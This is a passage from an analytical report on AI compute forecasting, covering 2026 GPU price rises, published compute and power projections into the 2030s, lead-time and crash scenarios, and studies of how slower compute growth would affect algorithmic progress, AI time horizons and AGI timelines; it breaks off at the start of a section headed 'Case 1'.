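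The record gives only weak support to either side. If price-performance responded quickly to spending or output, the boom since 2022 should have sped up its improvement. The 1.49x estimate may be an early sign of this, but the difference from earlier rates is small and could come from Epoch AI's new method. If the response is slow, the boom's research would improve price-performance in the early 2030s, and any damage from flat spending would appear mostly in the late 2030s.

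### Higher prices in 2026

Computing became more expensive in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported a 30% rise in GPU rental prices, which it attributed to tight supply. With computing per dollar improving 1.4x a year, a rise of that size cancels about nine months of progress.

Rents have risen much further since then. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing figures that the investor a16z took from the data company Ornn, reports that rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 between January and late October. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54% from the same data, so the exact figures are doubtful, but both reports show steep rises.

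The size of the rise also depends on which prices one counts. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median advertised rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020–2023 and fell for older ones. The mix of chips on offer changed over those two years, which probably explains some of the increase.

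Some purchase prices have risen too. The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, went from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A buyer now gets little more than half as much computing per dollar from the same product. Large companies are better protected because they sign long supply agreements. Epoch AI's 1.49x trend ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these increases.

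Most of the increase in rents looks like the result of scarcity. An H100 does the same work in October as it did in January, so worse technology can't explain its higher rent. Even six-year-old A100s became more expensive to rent, which happens when customers can't get enough new chips. Rents had fallen in the first quarter, by about 23% for the H100 and B200 at their lowest, before demand picked up in the spring.

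The memory shortage is more worrying because it raises the cost of making new chips. At the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of component costs, and components made up about a quarter of chip prices. If memory prices doubled and chipmakers passed on only the extra cost, chips would become about 17% more expensive, setting price-performance back by five or six months. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, and new factories should begin to ease the shortage around then.

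If new chips still cost more per operation once those factories are running, there will be good reason to doubt the long-run trend. If the higher cost is due to scarcity, a slowdown in spending would help to relieve it. Rents and margins would fall as demand stopped exceeding supply, and computing per dollar could improve unusually fast in the first year or two after budgets level off.

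## Published projections of total compute into the 2030s

Total compute grows at the same rate as price-performance only when budgets are flat. A forecaster also has to account for spending, chip supply and power, and judge which of them will run short first. Few published forecasts of this kind go past 2030.

### The main projections

The AI Futures Project published a compute forecast in April 2025 alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. It uses the same growth rates as romeo's supply model, 1.35x a year for chip efficiency and 1.65x for chip production, so the world's compute stock grows about 2.25x a year. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects this growth to take the stock from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. In this forecast, packaging and memory limit production until then, after which wafers become the limit and growth in chip production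 falls to around 1.25x a year. If efficiency kept improving at 1.35x a year, the computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 1.7x a year.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on this work. It projects 373 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, with growth slowing to 1.25x a year by the end of that period. It also reports that the AI Futures Project had expected 435 GW by 2030, and argues that this is too high because of the limit on lithography machines. An earlier Europe 2031 draft gives the AI Futures Project's newer figure, about 300 GW by 2030, and extends it with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens towards a ceiling.

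The newer figure fits Dean's original assumptions better than 435 GW does. In Dean's table, new chips need about 33 GW in 2027, and power per unit of chip area rises about 20% a year. If chip production then grows 1.25x a year, the power needed for new chips grows 1.5x a year, and the world total reaches about 300 GW at the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates present trends only to 2030. Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing 4–5x a year until then, and the world's installed computing power to grow 2.3x a year. Training compute has room to grow faster than the total because a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts.

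Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does go past 2030. It contains three scenarios for the hardware cost of the largest training cluster:

- In the median scenario, the cost rises about 3x a year to $200 billion in 2030, then 20% a year.
- In the aggressive scenario, it reaches $1 trillion in 2030, then rises 30% a year.
- In the conservative scenario, AI disappoints investors and the cost levels off at $30 billion.

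Price-performance improves 1.3x a year in all three scenarios. If that continues, training compute after 2030 grows about 1.6x a year in the median scenario, 1.7x in the aggressive one and 1.3x in the conservative one, not counting any gain from longer training runs. Growth in the median scenario falls abruptly from 4.6x a year to 1.6x only because Epoch AI changed the growth rate of investment at a single date, so the drop isn't evidence that a real slowdown would be sudden.

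Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion for the median cluster in 2030 and $2 trillion for the aggressive one. It lowered both after comparing the power that all the training runs together would need with the around 100 GW it assumed AI data centres would have by 2030. That 100 GW estimate now looks too low, since AI data centres are on course for about 60 GW by the end of 2026.

### Comparing the projections

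Power is the easiest common unit, but estimates of current power use differ almost threefold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives just over 10 GW for the chips counted that January. Epoch AI's later estimate for AI data centres in late 2025 is 30 GW. It is likely that the first figure covers only the hardware and the second covers whole sites.

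Early forecasts were more accurate about computing capacity than about electricity. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that chipmakers had sold, but underestimated power use at 15 GW. For 2027, Dean projected 62 GW and RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) projected 68 GW. The industry may reach those levels about a year early. Comparing growth rates is therefore safer than comparing totals.

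The table gives growth in computing power. Where a source projects only gigawatts, the conversion to computing power starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and assumes that chips do 30% more computing per watt each year. The row for Epoch AI's lead-time model, which covers a single lab's budget, assumes that price-performance improves 1.4x a year.

| Projection | Quantity | Yearly growth before 2030 | Yearly growth after 2030 | AI power worldwide, end of 2030 | Shape |
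|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | World compute stock | 2.25x to the end of 2027 | No figure, but about 1.7x for new chips after 2027 | 435 GW, according to Europe 2031 | Taper |
| AI Futures Project, newer figure | World AI power | About 2x | – | 300 GW | Taper |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | World AI power | About 2x | About 1.5x in 2031 | 300 GW, then 373 GW in 2031 | Taper |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, 2025 | World compute stock | 2.3x | – | About 315 GW | Steady |
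| Epoch AI, median scenario, May 2025 | Largest training run | 4.6x | About 1.6x | About 100 GW | Sharp bend |
| Epoch AI, lead-time model, 2025 | One lab's compute | About 2.6x, falling to 2.1x | 1.8–2.0x | – | Taper |
| Nesov, May 2025 | Largest training system | About 3.5x to 2026 | 1.4x, later revised to about 1.55x | – | Sharp bend |
| OpenAI's plan, April 2026 | OpenAI's own capacity | About 2.3x | – | 30 GW for OpenAI alone | Taper |

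The 315 GW figure is the 30 GW base multiplied by 1.6 each year, the growth rate Epoch AI expects for AI energy demand. Epoch AI itself started from a lower base and got a much lower total.

Newer reporting puts near-term growth slightly higher. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that Epoch AI expects the number of AI chips to double about every nine months, or grow 2.5x a year, and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. The article starts from 20 million chips "today", in August 2026. If 20 million is instead the total sold by the end of 2025, the same growth rate gives about 320 million by the end of 2028.

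Most of the projections that go past 2030 put growth at around 1.5–1.7x a year, but they are not independent. Europe 2031 and the forecast from 80,000 Hours both rely on the AI Futures Project and on Dylan Patel's count of lithography machines. Dean used Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency and later commented on a draft of Epoch AI's three scenarios. The projections therefore amount to perhaps two separate estimates, one based on the supply of machines and one based on spending.

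Europe 2031's total could also be too high. It checks its 373 GW total against the assumption that half of all EUV capacity goes to AI, and the projection requires roughly 40–44%. EnergyNow (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm EIR that AI's share was 20–25% in 2025 and will be only about 30% by 2030. At 30%, Patel's machines would support about 265–290 GW in 2031, including the 30 GW that already existed, which would lower the total by about a quarter.

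### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has good reason to announce ambitious targets, but its plans also imply slower growth in computing power than it has had so far. In April 2026 it announced a target of 30 GW by 2030, according to UDN's *目標相當宏大 OpenAI擬在2030年算力增至30GW* (2026). Reaching that from 1.9 GW in 2025 would mean increasing its power capacity about 1.74x a year. With more efficient chips, its computing power would grow about 2.3x a year, compared with roughly 4x a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

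OpenAI's budget roughly matches its 30 GW target. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that the company plans to spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it first promised. If its capacity grows steadily to 30 GW and it rents at the 2025 price of about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, it will pay around $650 billion from 2026 to 2030. Raising the money is harder. UDN reports that OpenAI's own documents project that it will lose $85 billion in cash in 2028, even if revenue nearly doubles that year. Tangermann also cites reports that about half of the US data centres due to open have been delayed or cancelled, so 30 GW is better read as an upper estimate.

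### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Investors in Epoch AI's model wait to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates how long each kind of expansion takes:

| What the lab needs | Value of the lab's compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | One to two years |
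| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | Two to three years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | About two years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | Four to five years |

The estimate of one extra year per tenfold increase comes from the range between $30 million and $300 billion. Over those four tenfold steps, the wait grows from almost nothing to about four and a half years. Later in the same post, however, Epoch AI says the added wait might be "4 months instead of 8 months", which implies a central estimate of eight months.

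The model starts with OpenAI in mid-2025, with about $15 billion worth of compute growing 2.2x a year. Without longer waits, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2030, after 1.8 tenfold increases. Adding one year for each tenfold increase gives 2032, but Epoch AI's post gives 2035, so the delays must compound.

One way to reproduce the result is to treat each 2.2x increase as a separate investment. Before lead times lengthened, each took a year. On a log scale, a 2.2x increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so each adds about four months to the lead time. The first takes 1.34 years, the second 1.68, the third 2.03 and so on. The table shows when OpenAI would reach each level.

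| Value of OpenAI's compute | No added delay | Eight months per tenfold increase | One year per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73 billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| $160 billion | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| $350 billion | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 |
| $1 trillion | 2030 | 2034 | 2036 |

Epoch AI's date of about 2035 falls between the last two columns. With only four months per tenfold increase, OpenAI would reach that point in 2032. The date depends heavily on the number of months per tenfold increase, for which Epoch AI gives two values.

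In this model, spending still grows about 1.3–1.45x a year in the early 2030s. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, OpenAI's computing power grows 1.8–2.0x a year, faster than in most of the other projections. Longer lead times alone would produce a fairly mild taper.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why the delays might be shorter. With better benchmarks, investors could judge a new model's value before it goes on sale. Developers could apply for permits before they have funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots could eventually speed up construction. The best example of a shortened lead time is xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years.

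Colossus shows that a determined company can build a data centre much faster than usual. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, when the longest waits in the model are for chip factories. Epoch AI still expects growth to slow, but is less sure by how much.

In the model, a lab also needs a new chip factory once its own compute is worth $300 billion. But factories serve the whole industry, whose combined capex is already heading for $1 trillion a year. Chipmakers are therefore building factories now, before any one lab reaches $300 billion, so part of the wait for new factories will be over by the time a lab needs the chips.

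### How a taper could turn into a sharp bend

Long lead times slow growth gently while investors stay patient, but they also make a crash more likely. A company that orders buildings and chips years ahead has to guess what demand will be when they are ready, and its competitors are guessing from much the same evidence. If most of them guess too high, the new capacity comes online at the same time, rents fall, and companies that borrowed against those rents struggle to repay. Lenders then become wary even of companies with good businesses, and orders fall across the industry.

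Nesov expects something like this in the early 2030s, with many AI companies failing and growth restarting from a lower base. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* estimates that demand for AI output is growing 6–10x a year, which can't last, and that growth in supply will catch up around 2028. Oversupply would probably follow, and rents for older chips would fall towards the cost of running them. It forecasts data-centre capex of $2 trillion in 2028, increasingly funded by debt. At least half of the money goes on chips, which lose value quickly and so give lenders poor security. RenewEconomy calls its figures for 2027 and 2028 only directional.

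Others see no bubble. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) that demand for chips is real and that people confuse it with the stock market. OpenAI had cut back its video generator Sora to free chips for other services. That cutback and the rise in chip rents are good evidence against oversupply in 2026, but much weaker evidence against it in 2029, because shortages lead companies to order too much.

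Crashes have often followed infrastructure booms. Satariano and colleagues cite the railways in the 1800s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s, when companies that overspent went out of business before the technology delivered its benefits. None of those crashes ended the use of the technology, so they fit Nesov's picture of a fall followed by a restart, but they give no good basis for estimating how deep or long an AI crash would be.

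Memory chips are a closer comparison. Their makers paused construction after the losses of 2023, which helped cause the present shortage. A similar pause across the whole industry could hold back compute well into the 2030s, even after demand had recovered.

AI equipment also ages much faster than railways or fibre. A chip may last only five years, whereas railway tracks can outlast the company that laid them by decades. Suppose the world's compute stock has been doubling every year, and then spending falls by 80% and stays at that level. If price-performance keeps improving 1.4x a year, the stock would grow only about 1.1x a year for four years and hardly at all in the fifth, when the last chips from the boom wear out. Growth would then return to about 1.4x a year. A cut that deep would nearly stall compute growth, unlike the 50% cut considered earlier.

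The strongest labs might suffer less than the industry as a whole. If rents collapsed, a lab with money could cheaply take over failed competitors' capacity, and its compute could keep growing while the world's total barely grew. This wouldn't help a lab that depended on new investment to pay its bills.

### Deliberate slowing

None of the projections in the table allows for governments or laboratories deliberately slowing AI down. Epoch AI names tight regulation as one of the most credible reasons its trends might not continue, but doesn't estimate the effect.

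The AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), explores a deliberate slowdown. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as mainly a recommendation, so its dates shouldn't be read as a forecast of when compute will slow.

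The plan works mostly by controlling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would license the customers of chip factories, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They would also set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Buteau writes in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments would limit how fast companies could deploy new compute and auction the permits.

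Even so, compute would keep growing under this plan. The scenario's public dividend, which is tied to compute, rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as production expands. That growth depends on AI as capable as the best human experts, whereas the scaling-window argument is based on the assumption that such AI has not arrived.

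## Studies of how slower compute growth slows AI progress

Slower compute growth would slow AI progress moderately if algorithms kept improving at their present pace, and much more if researchers needed ever more compute to improve them.

### Two years of progress at a slower rate

If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 9x a year, or 81-fold in two years. The table shows how long the same increase would take if compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, roughly what limits on chipmaking might allow.

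| Yearly gain from algorithms after the slowdown | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for two years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x (no slowdown) | 4.5x | 2.9 years |
| 2x | 3x | 4.0 years |
| 1.5x (in proportion to compute) | 2.25x | 5.4 years |
| 1.25x | 1.9x | 7.0 years |

80,000 Hours' estimate of three to five years for slower compute growth alone already allows for algorithmic progress slowing almost in proportion, since five years corresponds to algorithms improving about 1.6x a year. It argues that algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers with more compute can run more experiments, and with enough of it can even search for better algorithms by brute force. Its estimate rises to five to seven years if the research workforce also grows more slowly, and the upper end of that range matches the last row of the table.

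### AI time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that an AI system completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use two equations to work out how slower compute growth would affect it:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

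Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of algorithms, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective training compute. In the second, researchers improve algorithms faster when they have more compute for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

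If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude a year. Algorithmic progress therefore slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the 5.4-year case. If the time horizon also follows a power law in effective compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from about 2018 to 2025. This is only weak support for the power law, because many things grew steadily over those years. Whitfill and colleagues also tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how well each model's training data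 matched its size. At that slope, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the test covered only two families, and gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

Under OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI able to do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute level off, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

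A shortage of text could cause such a levelling-off. Vladimir Nesov calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the best use of a 2028 training system might require 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest recently disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Models can reuse the same text about five times with little loss, but not the 35 times needed to make up the difference. 80,000 Hours thinks reinforcement learning has largely solved this problem, since models can now generate their own training examples in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

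The study's dates already look too late. Time horizons used to double every seven months, but 80,000 Hours reports that they have doubled every four months since 2024 and passed 16 hours by September 2026. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, would take another 3.4 doublings. That would happen in late 2027 at the four-month rate or in autumn 2028 at the seven-month rate, so a slowdown from 2028 would hardly delay it.

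This speed-up also counts against strict proportionality, because compute growth didn't speed up too. Developers had found a new way to use compute, reinforcement learning. Proportionality could still hold until the next such discovery. If it does, a fall in compute growth from 3x to 1.5x would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about eleven.

Growth in research staff slightly reduces the effect of slower compute growth. When Whitfill and colleagues include it, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, which would reduce the 5.4 years in the example to about 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because developers would invest more in algorithms.

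### How much algorithmic gains depend on scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer (the design behind today's language models) with older ones, then measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

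Most components mattered little, each giving a gain of less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to Transformers, gave only 7.9x on small models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x.

When LSTMs and Transformers were trained at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the switch to early Transformers improved efficiency by 352x. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7x, and other changes 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. The first two grow with scale, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

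Without more compute, less than 88% of the progress would have been lost. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, about the scale of notable models in 2013, the same innovations would still have given a gain of around 20x. That is 37% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so growth in compute explains the other 63%. With that split, algorithms in the worked example would gain about 1.9x a year after the slowdown, and two years of progress would take 4.1 years.

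The 4.1-year delay assumes that researchers would have found the same innovations without growing compute. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm can look mediocre in small tests and perform far better in large ones. Slower compute growth would then make the best ideas harder to recognise as well as less valuable, and the delay would be longer.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the large numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. These numbers are also sensitive to how well the LSTM was tuned. The study only covers innovations through 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it didn't test improvements in training data. Some researchers think better data explains most algorithmic progress, and it isn't clear that finding better data requires ever more compute.

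### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A lab whose compute grows slowly might compensate by having more people design fewer, better experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs replace each other easily when the elasticity is above 1, but a lab needs them in fixed proportions when it is near zero.

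Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could see how the labs changed their research compute per employee in response.

Two models gave opposite results. In the model that used total research compute, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly easily. The other model counted how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, since experiments may have to grow as those models do. Its elasticity was −0.10, in effect zero, so adding researchers would not help without more of these large experiments.

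The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption held the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Neither model implies that algorithmic progress must slow in proportion to compute growth. In the first, labs can make up for scarce compute as long as they can keep hiring. In the second, a lab's supply of large experiments depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. If both grow more slowly, the ratio stays the same because the size of the experiments also grows more slowly. But AI systems that do research would help much less in the second model, since even a million of them would have to wait for the same few large experiments.

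### The lag between compute and progress

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects AI progress to slow visibly only two or three years after compute growth does, for two reasons. First, much larger training runs need new infrastructure and new data, and labs have to learn how to keep them from going wrong. Second, researchers who keep working with the same amount of compute run out of ideas only gradually.

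The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Part of the reason is that companies could learn to use their people and chips better once they stopped expanding so fast.

Whitfill and colleagues leave this lag out of their forecasts, but their equation for algorithms implies one. If both exponents equal 1, algorithms improve at any time by an amount proportional to experimental compute. When compute growth drops from 3x to 1.5x a year, algorithms improve 2.4x in the first year, 1.9x in the second and 1.7x in the third, before approaching 1.5x. The first 81-fold increase in effective compute then takes about 4.3 years, compared with 5.4 without the lag. The time needed to learn to use new hardware, and then to train and release models, would lengthen the lag further.

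### AI-assisted research as an offset

AI systems that help with research could make up for some of the missing compute, and the labs say they already speed up the work. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these reports:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
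- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

According to 80,000 Hours, the estimated productivity gain from AI in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Other estimates are lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4–2x, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI makes programmers at AI companies about twice as productive.

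None of these figures measures research progress. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. If programming is half of someone's job, making it ten times faster only about doubles what they get done.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases research effort by 9%, less than the 15% that self-sustaining acceleration would need. They get the 9% by spreading Anthropic's 4x figure, which they consider very likely too high, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

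A loop too weak to sustain itself can still offset a slowdown. If research effort doubled over those 16 points, it rose 4.4% per point, and each gain in effective compute would eventually lead to another gain 28% as large, which would lead to another 28% as large as that, and so on. Together, the gains would add up to 1 / (1 − 0.28) times the original gain, so progress would end up about 1.4 times as fast as without the loop. The table applies this to the case where everything else slows in proportion to compute.

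| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Time for two years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.4 years |
| 1.4x | 2% | 4.7 years |
| 2x | 4% | 3.9 years |
| 4x | 9% | 2.4 years |

With the feedback in the last row, AI would almost cancel the slowdown, but there is little sign yet of feedback that strong. By the same estimates, the 16 points correspond to about a 12-fold increase in effective compute over more than a year, which is roughly the 9x a year that the example assumes without any feedback. Research also needs inputs other than labour. If people account for a third of research inputs, making them four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6x, and two years of progress takes about 4.4 years.

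AI's help with research may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster. But a program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient, and after that progress depends on the parts of research where AI helps less. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms work only with enough training compute. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving too, however good the AI researchers were.

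Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more optimistic about the loop. In this model, progress can accelerate without any growth in compute or staff, but only if AI takes over more research tasks and also does more research with each unit of compute, both at a fast enough rate. Without the efficiency gains, labs spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't take over more tasks, progress is limited by the work that people still have to do.

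Each condition has a score that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the spread to new tasks, based largely on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of simulations, but in none of the fifth where efficiency improves slowest.

The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so its 49% is not the chance that AI research would overcome a compute slowdown. The efficiency score also relies on measurements from years when compute was growing fast. If part of the measured gains came from that growth, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the score would be lower once compute growth slowed. A 7% reduction would bring it below 1.

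## Whether slower steady growth removes the drop in annual AGI probability

If compute growth tapers to a steady 1.5x or 1.6x a year, developers' compute will still increase every year. According to the scaling-window argument, the yearly probability of AGI will fall anyway. Whether it does depends on how much compute AGI needs and on how one defines the yearly probability.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

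The conditional annual probability is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. The unconditional annual probability is the share of a forecaster's total probability that falls in that year. The unconditional probability can fall even when nothing slows down, because part of the total falls in earlier years.

Suppose the conditional chance of AGI, meaning the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, stays at 10%. The unconditional chance then falls from 10% in the first year to 9% in the second (10% of the remaining 90%), 6.6% in the fifth and 3.9% in the tenth. Similarly, if a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next five years and a 25% chance in the five years after that, the unconditional chance halves while the conditional chance is 50% in both periods.

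The prediction from 80,000 Hours applies only if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032. But 80,000 Hours also suggests in a note that AGI is probably less likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the next five years, and even less likely in the 2040s. That pattern wouldn't be evidence of a slowdown, because it can also occur when the annual chance of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, stays constant.

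### A model based on effective compute

Suppose AGI needs a certain level of effective compute, nobody knows what that level is, and AGI arrives as soon as developers reach it. Then, as long as the chances are small:

yearly chance = chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year

The chance per order of magnitude, *q*, is the chance that the next tenfold increase is enough, given that all increases so far have fallen short. If developers gain *g* orders of magnitude in a year, the exact yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*g*. Slower growth lowers *g*, while how *q* changes depends on where one thinks the threshold lies.

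### How forecasters estimate the threshold

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about AI timelines if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it hadn't yet produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* trials have all failed. If each year from 1956 to 2020 was a trial, the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

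Davidson therefore uses a more general formula:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The chance on the first trial is 1/*N*, and *v* sets how slowly failures reduce it. Davidson's central choices are *N* = 300, based loosely on how long other ambitious technologies took, and *v* = 1. With these values, the chance is 1 in 364 after 64 failed years.

A trial can be a year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Under the compute definition, every tenfold increase is 231 trials, so each has nearly the same chance of producing AGI, though the chance declines gradually as failures accumulate. On Davidson's assumptions, compute grew by about 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, so four more without success would lower the chance per order of magnitude by at most 18%.

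Faster compute growth clearly raises the chance of AGI in this framework. With central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run costs $100 million by then and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Spending a thousand times more nearly doubles the orders of magnitude of compute gained after 2020, and the probability nearly doubles with it. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1–18%. Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI already was, so the method is more useful than the timeline.

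Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead estimates where the threshold is. The report forecasts transformative AI, not AGI, and bases its estimates on computation in nature. Its main family of hypotheses starts from the human brain and calculates the compute needed for training as follows:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the compute the model uses for the equivalent of one second of human thought. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain. *H* is the horizon, roughly how many seconds the model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. The last term is the number of horizons needed to train a model with *P* parameters. Cotra's central estimate of *P* is 3×10¹⁴.

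The horizon could be anything from a second to several years, and Cotra calls it the biggest source of uncertainty. The median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Three other hypotheses are based on the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the genome and the computation in all of evolution. Cotra combines the six hypotheses into one weighted distribution and reduces the probability of low requirements. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gives 10% of the weight to the possibility that every hypothesis greatly underestimates the compute needed.

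Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that the Bio Anchors report gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report was close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. The report expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x, mostly because algorithms improved about 3x a year instead of 1.3x. Because an error in one growth rate moved the forecast by decades, the examples below are best treated as illustrations.

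### Case 1: an equal chance per order of magnitude

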